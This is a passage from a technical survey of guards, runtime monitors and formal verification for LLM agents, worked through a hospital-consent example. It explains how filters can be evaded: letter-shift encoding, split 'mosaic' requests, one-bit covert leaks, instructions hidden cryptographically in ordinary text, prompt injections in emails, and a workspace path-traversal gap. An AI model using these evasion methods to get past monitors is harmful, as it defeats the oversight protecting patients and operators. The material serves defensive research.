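The formal model consists of a generator, a policy, and a guard. The generator is a program that takes a prompt and a seed, which fixes its random choices, and returns a finite string. The policy is a fixed set B of forbidden strings. The guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes, returning either "block" or "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted output. A guard that blocks everything is sound but useless, so this section covers when an exact guard exists.

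The answer depends on whether B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm correctly determines, for every string, whether it belongs to B. Amer and colleagues prove that if the generator can produce every finite string, then:

- an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable;
- if B is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

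One direction is immediate. If an algorithm decides B, the guard runs that algorithm on each output and blocks the members of B.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists and take any string w. Try all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator returns w. The search always ends because the generator can produce every string. Then run the guard on w and the prompt the search found. Since the guard is exact, it blocks w exactly when w is forbidden. This procedure works for every w, so it decides B.

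The claim about infinitely many errors follows from the same procedure. If it gave the wrong answer for only finitely many strings, a programmer could list those strings in a table and reverse the answer for each. The corrected procedure would decide B, which is impossible if B is undecidable. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all its errors are permitted outputs that it blocks.

The limit applies however the guard works, even if it is a second language model or makes random choices. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable B, every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

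### Wording is decidable, behavior is not

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. A finite-state machine can read a text once and determine whether any of the phrases occurs. It can also check a little of the surrounding text, for example by forbidding "diabetes" unless the next word is "leaflet".

Rules about what a program does, however, cannot always be checked exactly. Suppose the hospital assistant may write scripts, and the hospital forbids any script that would email a diagnosis to an insurer. A script could run an arbitrary computation and then send the email, in which case it sends the email if and only if the computation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computation, whether it finishes (the halting problem). Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every script, whether it will email the insurer.

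Rice's theorem generalizes this argument. Any property that depends only on a program's behavior, not on its code, is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. Rice's original version concerns the results that programs return. But a script can email the insurer and then run forever without returning a result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs.

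Running a harmful script eventually confirms that it is harmful, but a script that has sent nothing so far might still send something later. Amer and colleagues use this difference to show that training the model doesn't remove the problem either, because any generator that writes only harmless scripts must leave infinitely many harmless scripts unwritten.

Restricting the scripts can restore decidability. If the hospital accepts only scripts that are guaranteed to finish within a number of steps computable from their text, a guard can run each one in isolation and see what it would do. A new file format or programming language doesn't help unless it limits what the scripts can compute.

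If the forbidden set is infinite, no algorithm can determine from an arbitrary guard's code whether the guard is sound. This is true even of a policy that bans a single phrase, since infinitely many texts contain it. For any computation, we can build a guard that passes a text exactly when the computation finishes within as many steps as the text has characters. If the computation never finishes, this guard blocks everything and is sound. If it does finish, the guard passes all texts above a certain length, including forbidden ones. An algorithm that checked arbitrary guards for soundness would therefore solve the halting problem. People can still prove that a particular guard is sound.

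### Stopping an action instead of judging a text

Amer and colleagues also prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden traces is decidable. This adds a condition to Schneider's result, since a rule can be a safety property and still require a test that no algorithm can perform. Amer and colleagues relate their condition to *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006), which had already corrected the earlier account of what monitors can enforce.

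The important distinction for context rules is between a forbidden action and a forbidden text. No exact guard can handle the script that begins with an arbitrary computation, but a monitor can, because it lets the script run. If the computation never finishes, no email is sent. If it finishes, the script tries to email the insurer, and the monitor checks the consent register and blocks the email. The monitor prevents the forbidden email without predicting what the script will do, and it doesn't stop any script that would have followed the rule.

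This works only if the hospital can list the forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the definition of "send" must include them all.

The monitor loses its advantage over the guard when the violation is the delivery of a particular text. Suppose the assistant writes a script and sends it to an outside computer, and the rule forbids delivering any script that would cause harm there. Before allowing the delivery, the monitor has to determine whether the script is harmful, which is the same question the guard could not answer. Formally, the trace that writes a string w and then delivers it is forbidden exactly when w is in B, so an exact monitor would decide B. If the outside computer has its own monitor, the hospital can rely on that monitor to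 stop the harmful action when the script attempts it.

The hospital's rule combines both kinds of condition. The harness can look up the recipient's address and the patient's consent when the model requests an email, but deciding whether the email reveals a diagnosis requires a judgment about the text.

Amer and colleagues prove an undecidability result about messages that cause harm through their reader, but it requires a reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that it is not a theorem about persuasion, and an insurance clerk is not such a reader. An earlier problem with ordinary English sentences is that nobody has defined the set of sentences that reveal a diagnosis. The hospital could define it as whatever a certain classifier flags. That set is decidable and the classifier is an exact guard for it, but the guard would also enforce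 the classifier's mistakes.

### Bounded outputs, average errors and attackers

The guard theorem assumes a generator that can produce every finite string. Real systems limit the length of their outputs, so none of them meets this condition. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the generator can produce just the scripts used in the halting argument. But there are infinitely many of those scripts, and a length limit excludes all but finitely many, so real systems don't meet this weaker condition either.

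If output length is bounded, the set of forbidden strings is finite and therefore decidable, so an exact guard exists for any policy. In principle, the guard could be a table with an entry for each possible output. But for outputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10^5000 entries.

Besides the table's size, filling it in correctly is a problem. A script of a few lines could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and email the insurer if it finds one. The correct entry for this script depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is true. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the corresponding exact guard. They add that a particular bounded system might still have an exact guard, even an efficient one. With a length limit, the proof that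 an exact guard is impossible no longer applies, but the limit doesn't provide a way to build one.

The theorem also doesn't account for how often errors occur. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that nobody ever sends. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over outputs and any δ > 0, some sound guard blocks a permitted output with probability less than δ. Some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 1 − δ of the total probability, and the guard passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else. If almost all of the hospital's emails came from a finite stock of messages, staff could in principle review the whole stock and block anything outside it. For an undecidable policy, however, no single algorithm can do this review for every finite set.

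Amer and colleagues use three quantities to express how little a low average error protects against an attacker. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least

```
α · σ · λ
```

Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, half of those succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is at least $5 per request, even if the guard almost never makes a mistake on ordinary emails. A sound guard makes σ zero, which is the main reason to accept one that blocks too much.

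### Encoded and split messages

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to text that describes programs. They accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory and outputs are bounded, so they give a second argument that works for bounded outputs.

An insurer's email could contain a hidden instruction to encode the assistant's reply by shifting every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "diabetes" becomes "gldehwhv". The reply would get past a phrase filter, and the insurer could decode it. Glukhov and colleagues assume that if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version the recipient can decode. They also assume that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows.

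Suppose a policy permits one string and forbids another, and a code turns the forbidden string into the permitted one. The recipient may know this code, so the permitted string might be an encoding of the forbidden one, and the filter must block it. The same argument applies to every other permitted string, so the filter can enforce only a policy that permits everything or one that permits nothing.

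This result is compatible with the finding that bounded outputs always have an exact guard. Amer and colleagues point out that their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas here the status of a string depends on what its recipient can decode. The assumption about codes is also severe, since it would forbid "See you on Tuesday" merely because two people might have agreed on a secret meaning for it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover a check that examines the input and output together. Such a check might detect the instruction to shift letters, though they expect it to face undecidability and attacks that split a message into parts.

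These attacks, which Glukhov and colleagues call Mosaic Prompts, build a forbidden result from permitted pieces. In one of their examples, a user asks in three separate conversations for an email inviting people to download a file, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request is fairly ordinary, but together the answers make a program for stealing passwords. A filter that checks each conversation separately cannot detect the combination. The attack is limited because the user often has to know already how the pieces fit together.

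Even a system with only two permitted outputs can leak a secret one bit at a time. Suppose the assistant may send the insurer only "Received" or "Under review". If the insurer's hidden instructions make the assistant choose between them based on the diagnosis, ten replies can single out one of 1,024 diagnoses, although every reply satisfies any rule about wording. The hospital could cap the number of replies, and a monitor can enforce the cap exactly, because it is a safety property. The cap would limit the leak, but only a fixed reply would remove this channel.

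Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the problem belongs to computer security rather than machine learning. They recommend pre-approved templates for inputs and outputs where practical, and access controls that keep untrusted sources away from sensitive tools and data. Both measures are more like the hospital's send-email rule than a text classifier.

### Filters that would take too long

An exact filter may exist and still be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove results of this kind for filters that check prompts before an untrusted language model processes them. Such a filter has to run faster than the model, since otherwise the filter's owner could use the same computing power to replace the model.

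Their construction hides an instruction in ordinary text. When a language model writes, random numbers select each word from the plausible candidates. An attacker replaces those numbers with an encrypted instruction. Because good encryption looks random, the resulting prompt looks like any innocent prompt from the same source. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

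The filter could do the same if it had the key, so the attacker locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The puzzle used here asks for

```
r^(2^t)  mod n,     where n = p · q
```

and p and q are large primes. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The attacker picks t so that the model has time to finish and the faster filter does not.

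The theorems of Ball and colleagues differ in what they assume:

| What the theorem covers | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with no secret shared in advance | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts, where attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All that run in polynomial time |
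| Prompts, where the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model |

Theorists usually consider an algorithm practical if it runs in polynomial time. For outputs, Ball and colleagues also construct the standard of harm. An outside judge, representing the world's reaction, solves the puzzle hidden in the text and rates the text as harmful. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this judge.

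Every theorem on the list is about models that exist in principle. Ball and colleagues grant that the model they construct may be contrived, because it searches its prompts for hidden ciphertext. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum flaw that had seemed theoretical. That precedent is a reason not to call a text filter unbreakable, but it doesn't show that any deployed model has the weakness.

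For rules about actions, Ball and colleagues' theorems don't support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. An insurer's email might contain an instruction that no practical filter could detect. To act on it, the assistant would still have to submit a request to email the insurer, and the monitor would look up the recipient and the consent without interpreting any text.

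### Five versions of the hospital's rule

Small changes in wording move the hospital's rule from one category to another:

| Rule | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may email an insurer about a patient only while that patient's consent is on file. | Exactly | The harness observes each request and can refuse it. |
| Without consent, no email to an insurer may contain a phrase from a fixed list of diagnoses. | Exactly | A finite-state machine can search the text. |
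| The assistant may not write a script that would email an insurer without consent. | Only with over-blocking | An exact guard would solve the halting problem. |
| Without consent, no email to an insurer may reveal the diagnosis in any wording or code. | Only with over-blocking | Almost any text could carry the information. |
| The assistant must eventually delete its copy of the record. | Not by a monitor that can only stop it | No finite trace breaks the rule. |

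Exact enforcement can be of little use. A monitor can enforce the rule about listed phrases perfectly and still allow "her blood sugar has been a worry for years". The rule about scripts is unnecessary if the hospital monitors the scripts as they run, because the rule about emails then covers them too.

Only the rule against revealing the diagnosis in any form comes close to what the patient wants. The simplest sound way to enforce it is to hold every email to the insurer until the patient consents, even harmless ones such as a change of address. An even stricter requirement is that the insurer be unable to infer anything about the diagnosis from the assistant's behavior. Checking this requires comparing different possible runs. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that monitors cannot in general enforce such requirements, although Schneider observes that a monitor can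 enforce a stricter rule that implies them.

Amer and colleagues point out that overly strict rules are not automatically safe, because a blocked message may have contained a warning that somebody needed. Holding an insurer's mail for a week rarely hurts a patient, but if the hospital applied the same caution to email between clinicians, it could hold back a note about a drug allergy.

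## Proofs that hold whatever the model outputs

A monitor that checks each email to an insurer against the consent register is a program, so it can have bugs. Proving that it works requires an assumption about the language model that sends it requests. The safest is the arbitrary-oracle assumption, used in the short proof about consent, that the model may return any value of the allowed type.

### A model with no code

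Moon and Varshney build on this assumption in containment verification, a method for proving properties of the harness. They express it in Dafny by declaring the model as a method with no body. For the hospital assistant, the declaration could look like this:

```
datatype Action =
    OpenRecord(patient: Id)
  | EmailClinician(patient: Id, to: Id, body: string)
  | EmailInsurer(patient: Id, to: Id, body: string)
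  | Finish(answer: string)

method {:extern} AskModel(input: string) returns (action: Action)
```

The verifier has no information about `AskModel` except that it returns an `Action`. A proof about the program that calls `AskModel` must therefore cover every kind of action, with every possible patient, recipient and text. Verification tools have long treated unknown values this way, a technique called "havoc".

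The assumption covers a model that misreads a record, one that obeys an instruction hidden in an insurer's email, and one that looks for a way around the rules. It also covers models that don't exist yet, so the hospital can replace its model without redoing the proof. Moon and Varshney compare the verified harness to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity if active control fails.

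A proof that allows any model output can't rely on anything the model does well. For example, it can't show that the assistant ever answers a clinician, because the model might return `OpenRecord` forever.

### Two machines and a relation between them

The code of a real harness contains many details unrelated to the rule, such as database tables and mail headers. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the system twice, first as an abstract machine short enough for a person to compare with the intended rule, and then as a concrete machine that follows the program.

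Each machine has a set of states and a starting state. At each step it receives an action from the model, produces a boundary event, and moves to a new state. A boundary event represents an effect on the outside world, such as an email leaving the hospital. If the harness refuses the action, the step produces an event with no effect. The same action can lead to different outcomes, so the machines can represent a consent form that happens to arrive during a step.

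For the hospital's rule, the two machines could be:

| | Abstract machine | Concrete machine |
|---|---|---|
| State | The set of patient-insurer pairs with consent in force | A table with a dated row for each signature and each revocation |
| Event | "Disclosed patient p's diagnosis to insurer i", or nothing | An email with an address and a body, or nothing |
| Policy | A disclosure occurs only if the pair (p, i) is in the set | An email about p goes to i only if the latest row for that pair is a signature |

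The policy is a condition Π on a single step, and it may refer to the old state, the action, the event and the new state. Proving that the abstract machine satisfies Π is easy, because the only step that produces a disclosure first checks that the pair is in the set.

Refinement extends this result to the concrete machine. It uses a relation R between states and a relation Q between events. Here R holds between a set and a table if the set contains exactly the pairs whose latest row is a signature. Q holds between a disclosure and the email that makes it, and between "nothing" and "nothing". Write m for abstract states and c for concrete ones, with f and e for their events. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if:

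```
Start:    R(m₀, c₀)

Step:     if R(m, c) holds and the concrete machine can go   c —a/e→ c′,
          then the abstract machine can go                   m —a/f→ m′
          with R(m′, c′) and Q(f, e)

Policy:   for steps matched in this way,
          Π_abstract(m, a, f, m′)  →  Π_concrete(c, a, e, c′)
```

Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the harness read a patient's first row instead of the latest. After a revocation, the concrete machine could email the insurer in a step where the abstract machine can only refuse. No abstract step would match, so the "Step" condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

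The soundness theorem applies when the abstract machine satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and the concrete machine refines the abstract one. The concrete machine then satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever actions the model chooses.

The proof is by induction. In any run of the concrete machine, the model chooses actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The two machines start in related states. When the abstract machine receives a₀, the "Step" condition guarantees a matching step that leaves the states related, so the same argument applies to a₁ and every later action. This produces a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. The model chose them in response to the concrete machine's history, which the abstract machine doesn't share, but the abstract machine satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions. Each abstract step therefore satisfies the policy, and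 the "Policy" condition extends this result to the matching concrete step.

Moon and Varshney include R and Q in the trusted base. This seems overcautious, because they appear in the argument but not in its conclusion. A badly chosen R or Q would make the conditions fail, but it could not let someone prove a false theorem. The concrete policy belongs in the trusted base, since a mistake there changes what the theorem means.

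### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer arranges an agent's work as a graph of nodes, and the framework moves from node to node according to the action that each one returns. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy of three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder.
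- It may call only the tools on a given list.
- It may take only a fixed number of steps.

To their knowledge, nobody had carried out a deductive verification of an agent framework before.

Language models did most of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the specification, the machines and the proofs, which Dafny then checked. Dafny rejects a faulty proof but not a faulty specification. A model with access to the code might write a specification that merely redescribes the program, so Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety properties without access to the code and compared the results with a version written with access to everything.

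The experiments covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. Each workflow had one run with access to the code and one without. Dafny accepted every final proof from the four runs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, so writing the proofs took far more computation than checking them.

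Dafny also confirmed that an executable program refines the concrete machine, then translated that program into Python. The guarantee applies to this generated program and depends on the translation being correct. Moon and Varshney tested the generated program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The rules are limited. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list. If the list included "send email", the agent could email any diagnosis to any insurer. The theorem allows policies about recipients and consent, but the PocketFlow study includes none. The file rule requires each path to start with the workspace path. If this is a plain text comparison, `/workspace/../payroll` passes, although on most systems it leads out of the workspace.

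### True because nothing happens

Suppose the hospital's specification requires every entry in the list `sentToInsurers` to have a matching consent, but the harness records outgoing mail in a different list, `outbox`, and never writes to `sentToInsurers`. The specification is then vacuously true, meaning that it holds because the list is empty and has no entry that could violate it. The assistant could email every diagnosis in the hospital and the specification would still hold.

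Moon and Varshney built checks against weak specifications. One removes most of the proof and requires Dafny to reject what remains, since a specification that the stripped proof still satisfied would require almost nothing. Another has a language model introduce a plausible error into the proof file and again requires a rejection. A more basic check confirms that the file parses and type-checks.

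A vacuous rule passed all of them. The document workflow adds each document it reads to a list called `docs_read`, and it may read only documents on an approved list. But Moon and Varshney's specification template had fields only for file paths, tool calls, permitted tools and the like, and none for documents. When the model did not have the code, it used the tool fields for documents, which gave a meaningful rule with a misleading name. When it had the code, it kept documents and tools separate and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the permitted list then held vacuously, and no rule limited which documents the agent could read.

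Both versions passed every check, because the checks had damaged other parts of the proof, where the requirements were real. Moon and Varshney propose also testing that each list mentioned in a rule is nonempty in at least one reachable state. This test would have caught this case, but it would miss a list that records only some of the emails, since one entry is enough to pass.

### Effect exclusivity

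The soundness theorem concerns boundary events in a formal model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and corresponds to an event in the model. They don't prove this, and a direct Python call, an open network connection or a flaw in the operating system could each let an effect bypass the interface. They therefore recommend also running the harness in a sandbox, which restricts what its process can reach, although sandboxes sometimes fail.

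The program that converts the model's text into a typed action needs particular care because, if it executes part of the text as code, the agent can act without producing any event. If it only misreads the text and returns the wrong action, the policy still holds, because the proof covers that action too.

Moon and Varshney argue that effect exclusivity doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it is a property of ordinary code. This is strictly true, since the model doesn't change whether a second route exists. But a more capable model is more likely to find a route that the developers missed, so the hospital should be less confident in an untested assumption of exclusivity when it installs a stronger model.

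The strength of the theorem also depends on which actions the interface offers. Suppose the hospital adds this one:

```
  | RunShell(command: string)
```

The corresponding event is "The harness ran this command". The policy could permit only a fixed list of commands, which would amount to a longer list of narrow actions. If it permits arbitrary commands, the theorem remains true but guarantees almost nothing, because a command can email the insurer without producing an `EmailInsurer` action. Because of the halting problem, a policy can't in general predict what an arbitrary command will do.

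At the other extreme, the hospital could remove `EmailInsurer` from the type. The model then couldn't request an email to an insurer, so the harness wouldn't need to check for one, but the hospital's staff would have to write to insurers themselves. Allowing more kinds of action makes the agent more useful but adds cases to the proof. PocketFlow has four kinds of action, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with dozens.

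### Evidence that travels with a skill

Organizations often get parts of an agent from someone else. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task, with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as contacting certain websites. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Alfredo Metere also treats the model as able to request anything. Skills pose an additional problem, because once a script starts it can act without making further tool calls. He therefore combines three layers:

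- An analyzer reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. The set must lie within the manifest. If a script builds new code while it runs, the analyzer assumes that it could do anything.
- The dispatcher, which passes the model's requests to the system, accepts only requests for capabilities in the manifest.
- A solver searches all sessions up to a fixed length, typically about 100 requests, for one in which the outside world changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log. A check during operation covers longer sessions.

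In Metere's worked example, a skill that fetches and summarizes web pages declared two capabilities. The analysis showed that its script also wrote to a cache folder, so the operator had to declare the write or change the script.

The publisher ships the results with the skill in a signed bundle. When the agent starts, the harness repeats the analyses and compares the results, so it doesn't have to rely on the publisher's claims. The approach comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In that scheme, a program's producer supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

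Metere's main theorem is false as stated. He claims that no capability outside the manifest ever appears in a session's trace, but he defines the trace to include requests that the dispatcher denied. A model that can request anything can request a capability outside the manifest, and the denied request would appear in the trace. His argument does support the weaker claim that no capability outside the manifest takes effect, which is the claim that matters to the hospital.

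He also claims that each request can leak at most log₂(n + 1) bits, where n is the number of declared capabilities. With three capabilities, the limit would be two bits. The formula accounts for which capability the model uses but not for the data it sends. For example, a single request to a permitted website could include a patient's whole record in the URL.

The published software falls short of the design. Its default analyzer searches scripts for known patterns, so it can miss a function that a script calls by another name. The software also checks sessions one at a time instead of using a solver. With n capabilities and K requests, the number of sessions grows as (n + 1)^K, which is about 10^60 for three capabilities and 100 requests. Metere describes this kind of search as feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight requests. These gaps matter because the harness stops asking a person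 to approve a skill's irreversible actions once the skill reaches the highest level of verification.

### A proof for every call

Metere's dispatcher and the PocketFlow harness apply fixed rules about which actions may run. Such rules can be awkward when the goal concerns a total or a final outcome. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000 including fees, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A limit on each payment would be needlessly strict, since only the total matters.

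In this design, the agent attaches a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock controls the agent's access to the outside world and holds the passport. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try again.

The required statement uses a model of each tool. Write D(i, s, s′) if calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, either during the call or at its end. Let C(s) mean that the contract holds in state s, and let v be the part of the state that the agent can see. Leaving aside delays, the agent has to prove, for every active state s:

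```
View(s) = v  ∧  C(s)   →   ∃s′ D(i, s, s′)   ∧   ∀s′ ( D(i, s, s′) → C(s′) )
```

The left side covers every state that fits what the agent sees, whatever is hidden from it. The last part requires the contract to hold in every state the call could lead to. The middle part, which Ciliberto and colleagues call enabledness, prevents vacuous proofs. Without it, if the tool's model listed no possible outcome for some input, the last part would be true simply because there were no outcomes to check, as with the PocketFlow rule and an empty list of tool calls.

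In the paper's example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating. The required statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later, a message contains an instruction to send the passport to an unknown address, and the agent's call to do so fails for the same reason. The Airlock blocks both calls without having to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

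Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction, and have checked in Lean, that the contract holds from its start until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The Airlock checks proofs but never searches for them, so a contract may contain conditions that no algorithm can decide in general. This is consistent with the limits on exact monitors because the Airlock is sound but not exact, since it also blocks permitted calls when the agent fails to find a proof.

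A practical difficulty is that the state can change during the seconds it takes to prepare a request, so the proof must also cover those possible changes. If patients can revoke consent at any moment, the hospital's assistant could never prove that sending a diagnosis to the insurer is safe, because a revocation might arrive before the email leaves. The hospital could instead provide an email tool that checks the register immediately before sending, but then the tool's check would enforce the rule and the agent's proof would add little.

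Proofs from an untrusted agent are also a security risk. Lean can execute code while it processes a file, and that code can add statements that have not been checked by Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each proof step. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many open conjectures language models can prove, describes two precautions against this. Only the source text of a proof leaves the model's isolated environment, and a separate checker then passes every statement through a fresh copy of the kernel. The kernel, the checker and the isolation must still be trusted.

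Ciliberto and colleagues also need the tool models to include everything that can happen during a call, the recorded state to describe the world correctly, and the contract to express the protection the parties want. Their counterpart to effect exclusivity is that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Without that isolation, each tool model would have to include everything the agent might do on its own while the tool runs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a contract language for an agent's network, file and program-execution effects, with theorems checked in Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues say that its guarantee also requires every effect to pass through the monitor.

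The three designs divide the work differently:

| Design | What someone must prove | Who supplies the proof | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | The harness follows the policy for every sequence of actions. | The harness's developer, before deployment | Dafny, before deployment |
| Proofs for agent skills | The skill's scripts and requests have no effects outside its manifest. | The skill's publisher, for each version | The harness, by repeating the analyses when it starts |
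| Proof-carrying contracts | This call keeps the contract in every case that the tool models allow. | The agent or a separate prover, for each call | The Airlock, before running the call |

Containment verification best fits the hospital's consent rule because the rule is simple to check and a single proof covers all later requests. Proof-carrying contracts suit goals that a fixed rule would express badly, but Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can write suitable contracts or whether agents can find the proofs in time.

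### Truthfulness and the meaning of text

A proof about the harness does not show that the diagnosis in an email is accurate. Moon and Varshney reply that the failures they worry about most, such as stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments or disabling monitoring, all require an action at the boundary. This is a good answer for those failures but a less satisfying one for an assistant that mainly produces text. A hospital could still make it possible to settle some questions of meaning by proof.

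One way to cover every letter is to use pre-approved templates, as Glukhov and colleagues recommend. The existing theorem would be enough if `EmailInsurer` accepted only a template's number, though the assistant could still choose the wrong template.

Another approach is to turn a judgment into a recorded fact. In the travel contract, the family and the agency agree on an "expert", here a particular model with a fixed prompt, and accept its hotel ratings as final. The expert gives the agency's partner hotel a 5, and the agent gets the same recorded rating if it asks again. The proof guarantees that the agent books no hotel with a recorded rating below 7. It doesn't guarantee that the hotel it books is good, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating.

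*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that marks a claim as verified only if Lean's kernel accepts a derivation of it from recorded tool outputs and an approved set of assumptions. In a hospital, this would stop the assistant from presenting an invented blood-sugar reading as verified, because no laboratory query would have returned it. But if the laboratory had mixed up two samples, the system could verify a false claim about the patient. An answer containing only true, verified claims can also mislead the clinician by leaving out a drug allergy.

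## Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Containment verification shows that a harness follows its policy. The policy may still fail its purpose, because several steps that it permits can together cause a disclosure the hospital wanted to prevent. A rule about such a sequence requires a record of earlier events and a second kind of proof, which shows that no run the policy permits, however long, ends in such a disclosure.

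### A machine with four states

Suppose the hospital assistant keeps a file called `letter.txt` for its correspondence with an insurer. The assistant may email the letter freely while the letter contains only routine matters. Once the letter might contain the patient's diagnosis, the assistant may email it only while the patient's consent is in force. For one patient and one insurer, the monitor needs four states, because it has to track whether consent is in force and whether the letter is clean or marked as possibly containing the diagnosis.

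| Event | Effect on the state | Permitted when |
|---|---|---|
| The patient consents | Consent becomes "yes" | Always |
| The patient revokes consent | Consent becomes "no" | Always |
| The assistant copies the record into the letter | The letter becomes marked | Always |
| The assistant replaces the letter with a blank template | The letter becomes clean | Always |
| The assistant emails the letter to the insurer | None | The letter is clean or consent is "yes" |

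The machine starts with no consent and a clean letter. One run could go like this:

| | Event | Consent afterward | Letter afterward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email the letter | No | Clean | Permitted |
| 2 | Patient consents | Yes | Clean | |
| 3 | Copy the record into the letter | Yes | Marked | Permitted |
| 4 | Patient revokes consent | No | Marked | |
| 5 | Email the letter | No | Marked | Blocked |
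| 6 | Replace the letter with a blank template | No | Clean | Permitted |

Events 1 and 5 are the same request to email the same file to the same recipient. Copying a record from one hospital file to another discloses nothing, and emailing the letter was fine the first time, so only the sequence breaks the rule. A monitor that has no memory and checks only the file name and recipient must permit both emails or block both.

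If the policy's author forgot to specify that copying the record marks the letter, the monitor would follow the policy exactly and still send the diagnosis at event 5.

### Agent-C

The four-state machine condenses the past into two facts. Agent-C, a framework from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, instead keeps the whole list of tool calls, with their arguments and outputs, and checks the rules against it. Its language has five predicates. "Forall" and "Exists" concern single calls. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires that two calls occur in order. In this language, part of the hospital's rule could be:

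```
before(
  email_insurer(patient=p, insurer=i, body=.*), True,
  f:find_consent(patient=q, insurer=j),
  q == p && j == i && output(f) == "signed"
    && state(consent_in_force(p, i)) == true
)
```

Whenever the assistant emails insurer i about patient p, it must already have looked up p's consent form for i and found it signed. The last line is a state check, a read-only query that the tool developers supply. The hospital needs it because "Before" relates only two events and cannot directly express that the patient has not revoked consent in between. The query checks this in the consent register.

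Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, with t and t′ standing for positions in the trace:

```
∀t.  tool(t) = email_insurer  →
     ∃t′.  t′ < t  ∧  tool(t′) = find_consent
           ∧  patient(t′) = patient(t)  ∧  insurer(t′) = insurer(t)
           ∧  output(t′) = "signed"  ∧  in_force(t)
```

Agent-C also translates the recorded events, adds the call that the model proposes, and passes everything to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 checks whether the run, including the proposed call, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. Checking whether every continuation satisfies them would be useless, since an agent can nearly always break a rule later. Suppose the assistant has only opened the record and now proposes to email the insurer. The formula requires an earlier `find_consent`, but there is none, and no later event can supply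 one. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and Agent-C rejects the call.

Agent-C checks a call against the rules before the call leaves the model. If it has access to the model's probabilities, it generates the call in pieces, first the name of the tool and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, the model generates only that argument again. The solver checks the rules once the call is complete, and if the check fails, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and tries again. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to prompt again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failures, it puts an error message into the model's input. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver reports that the formula is satisfiable, so it also blocks the call if the solver runs out of time.

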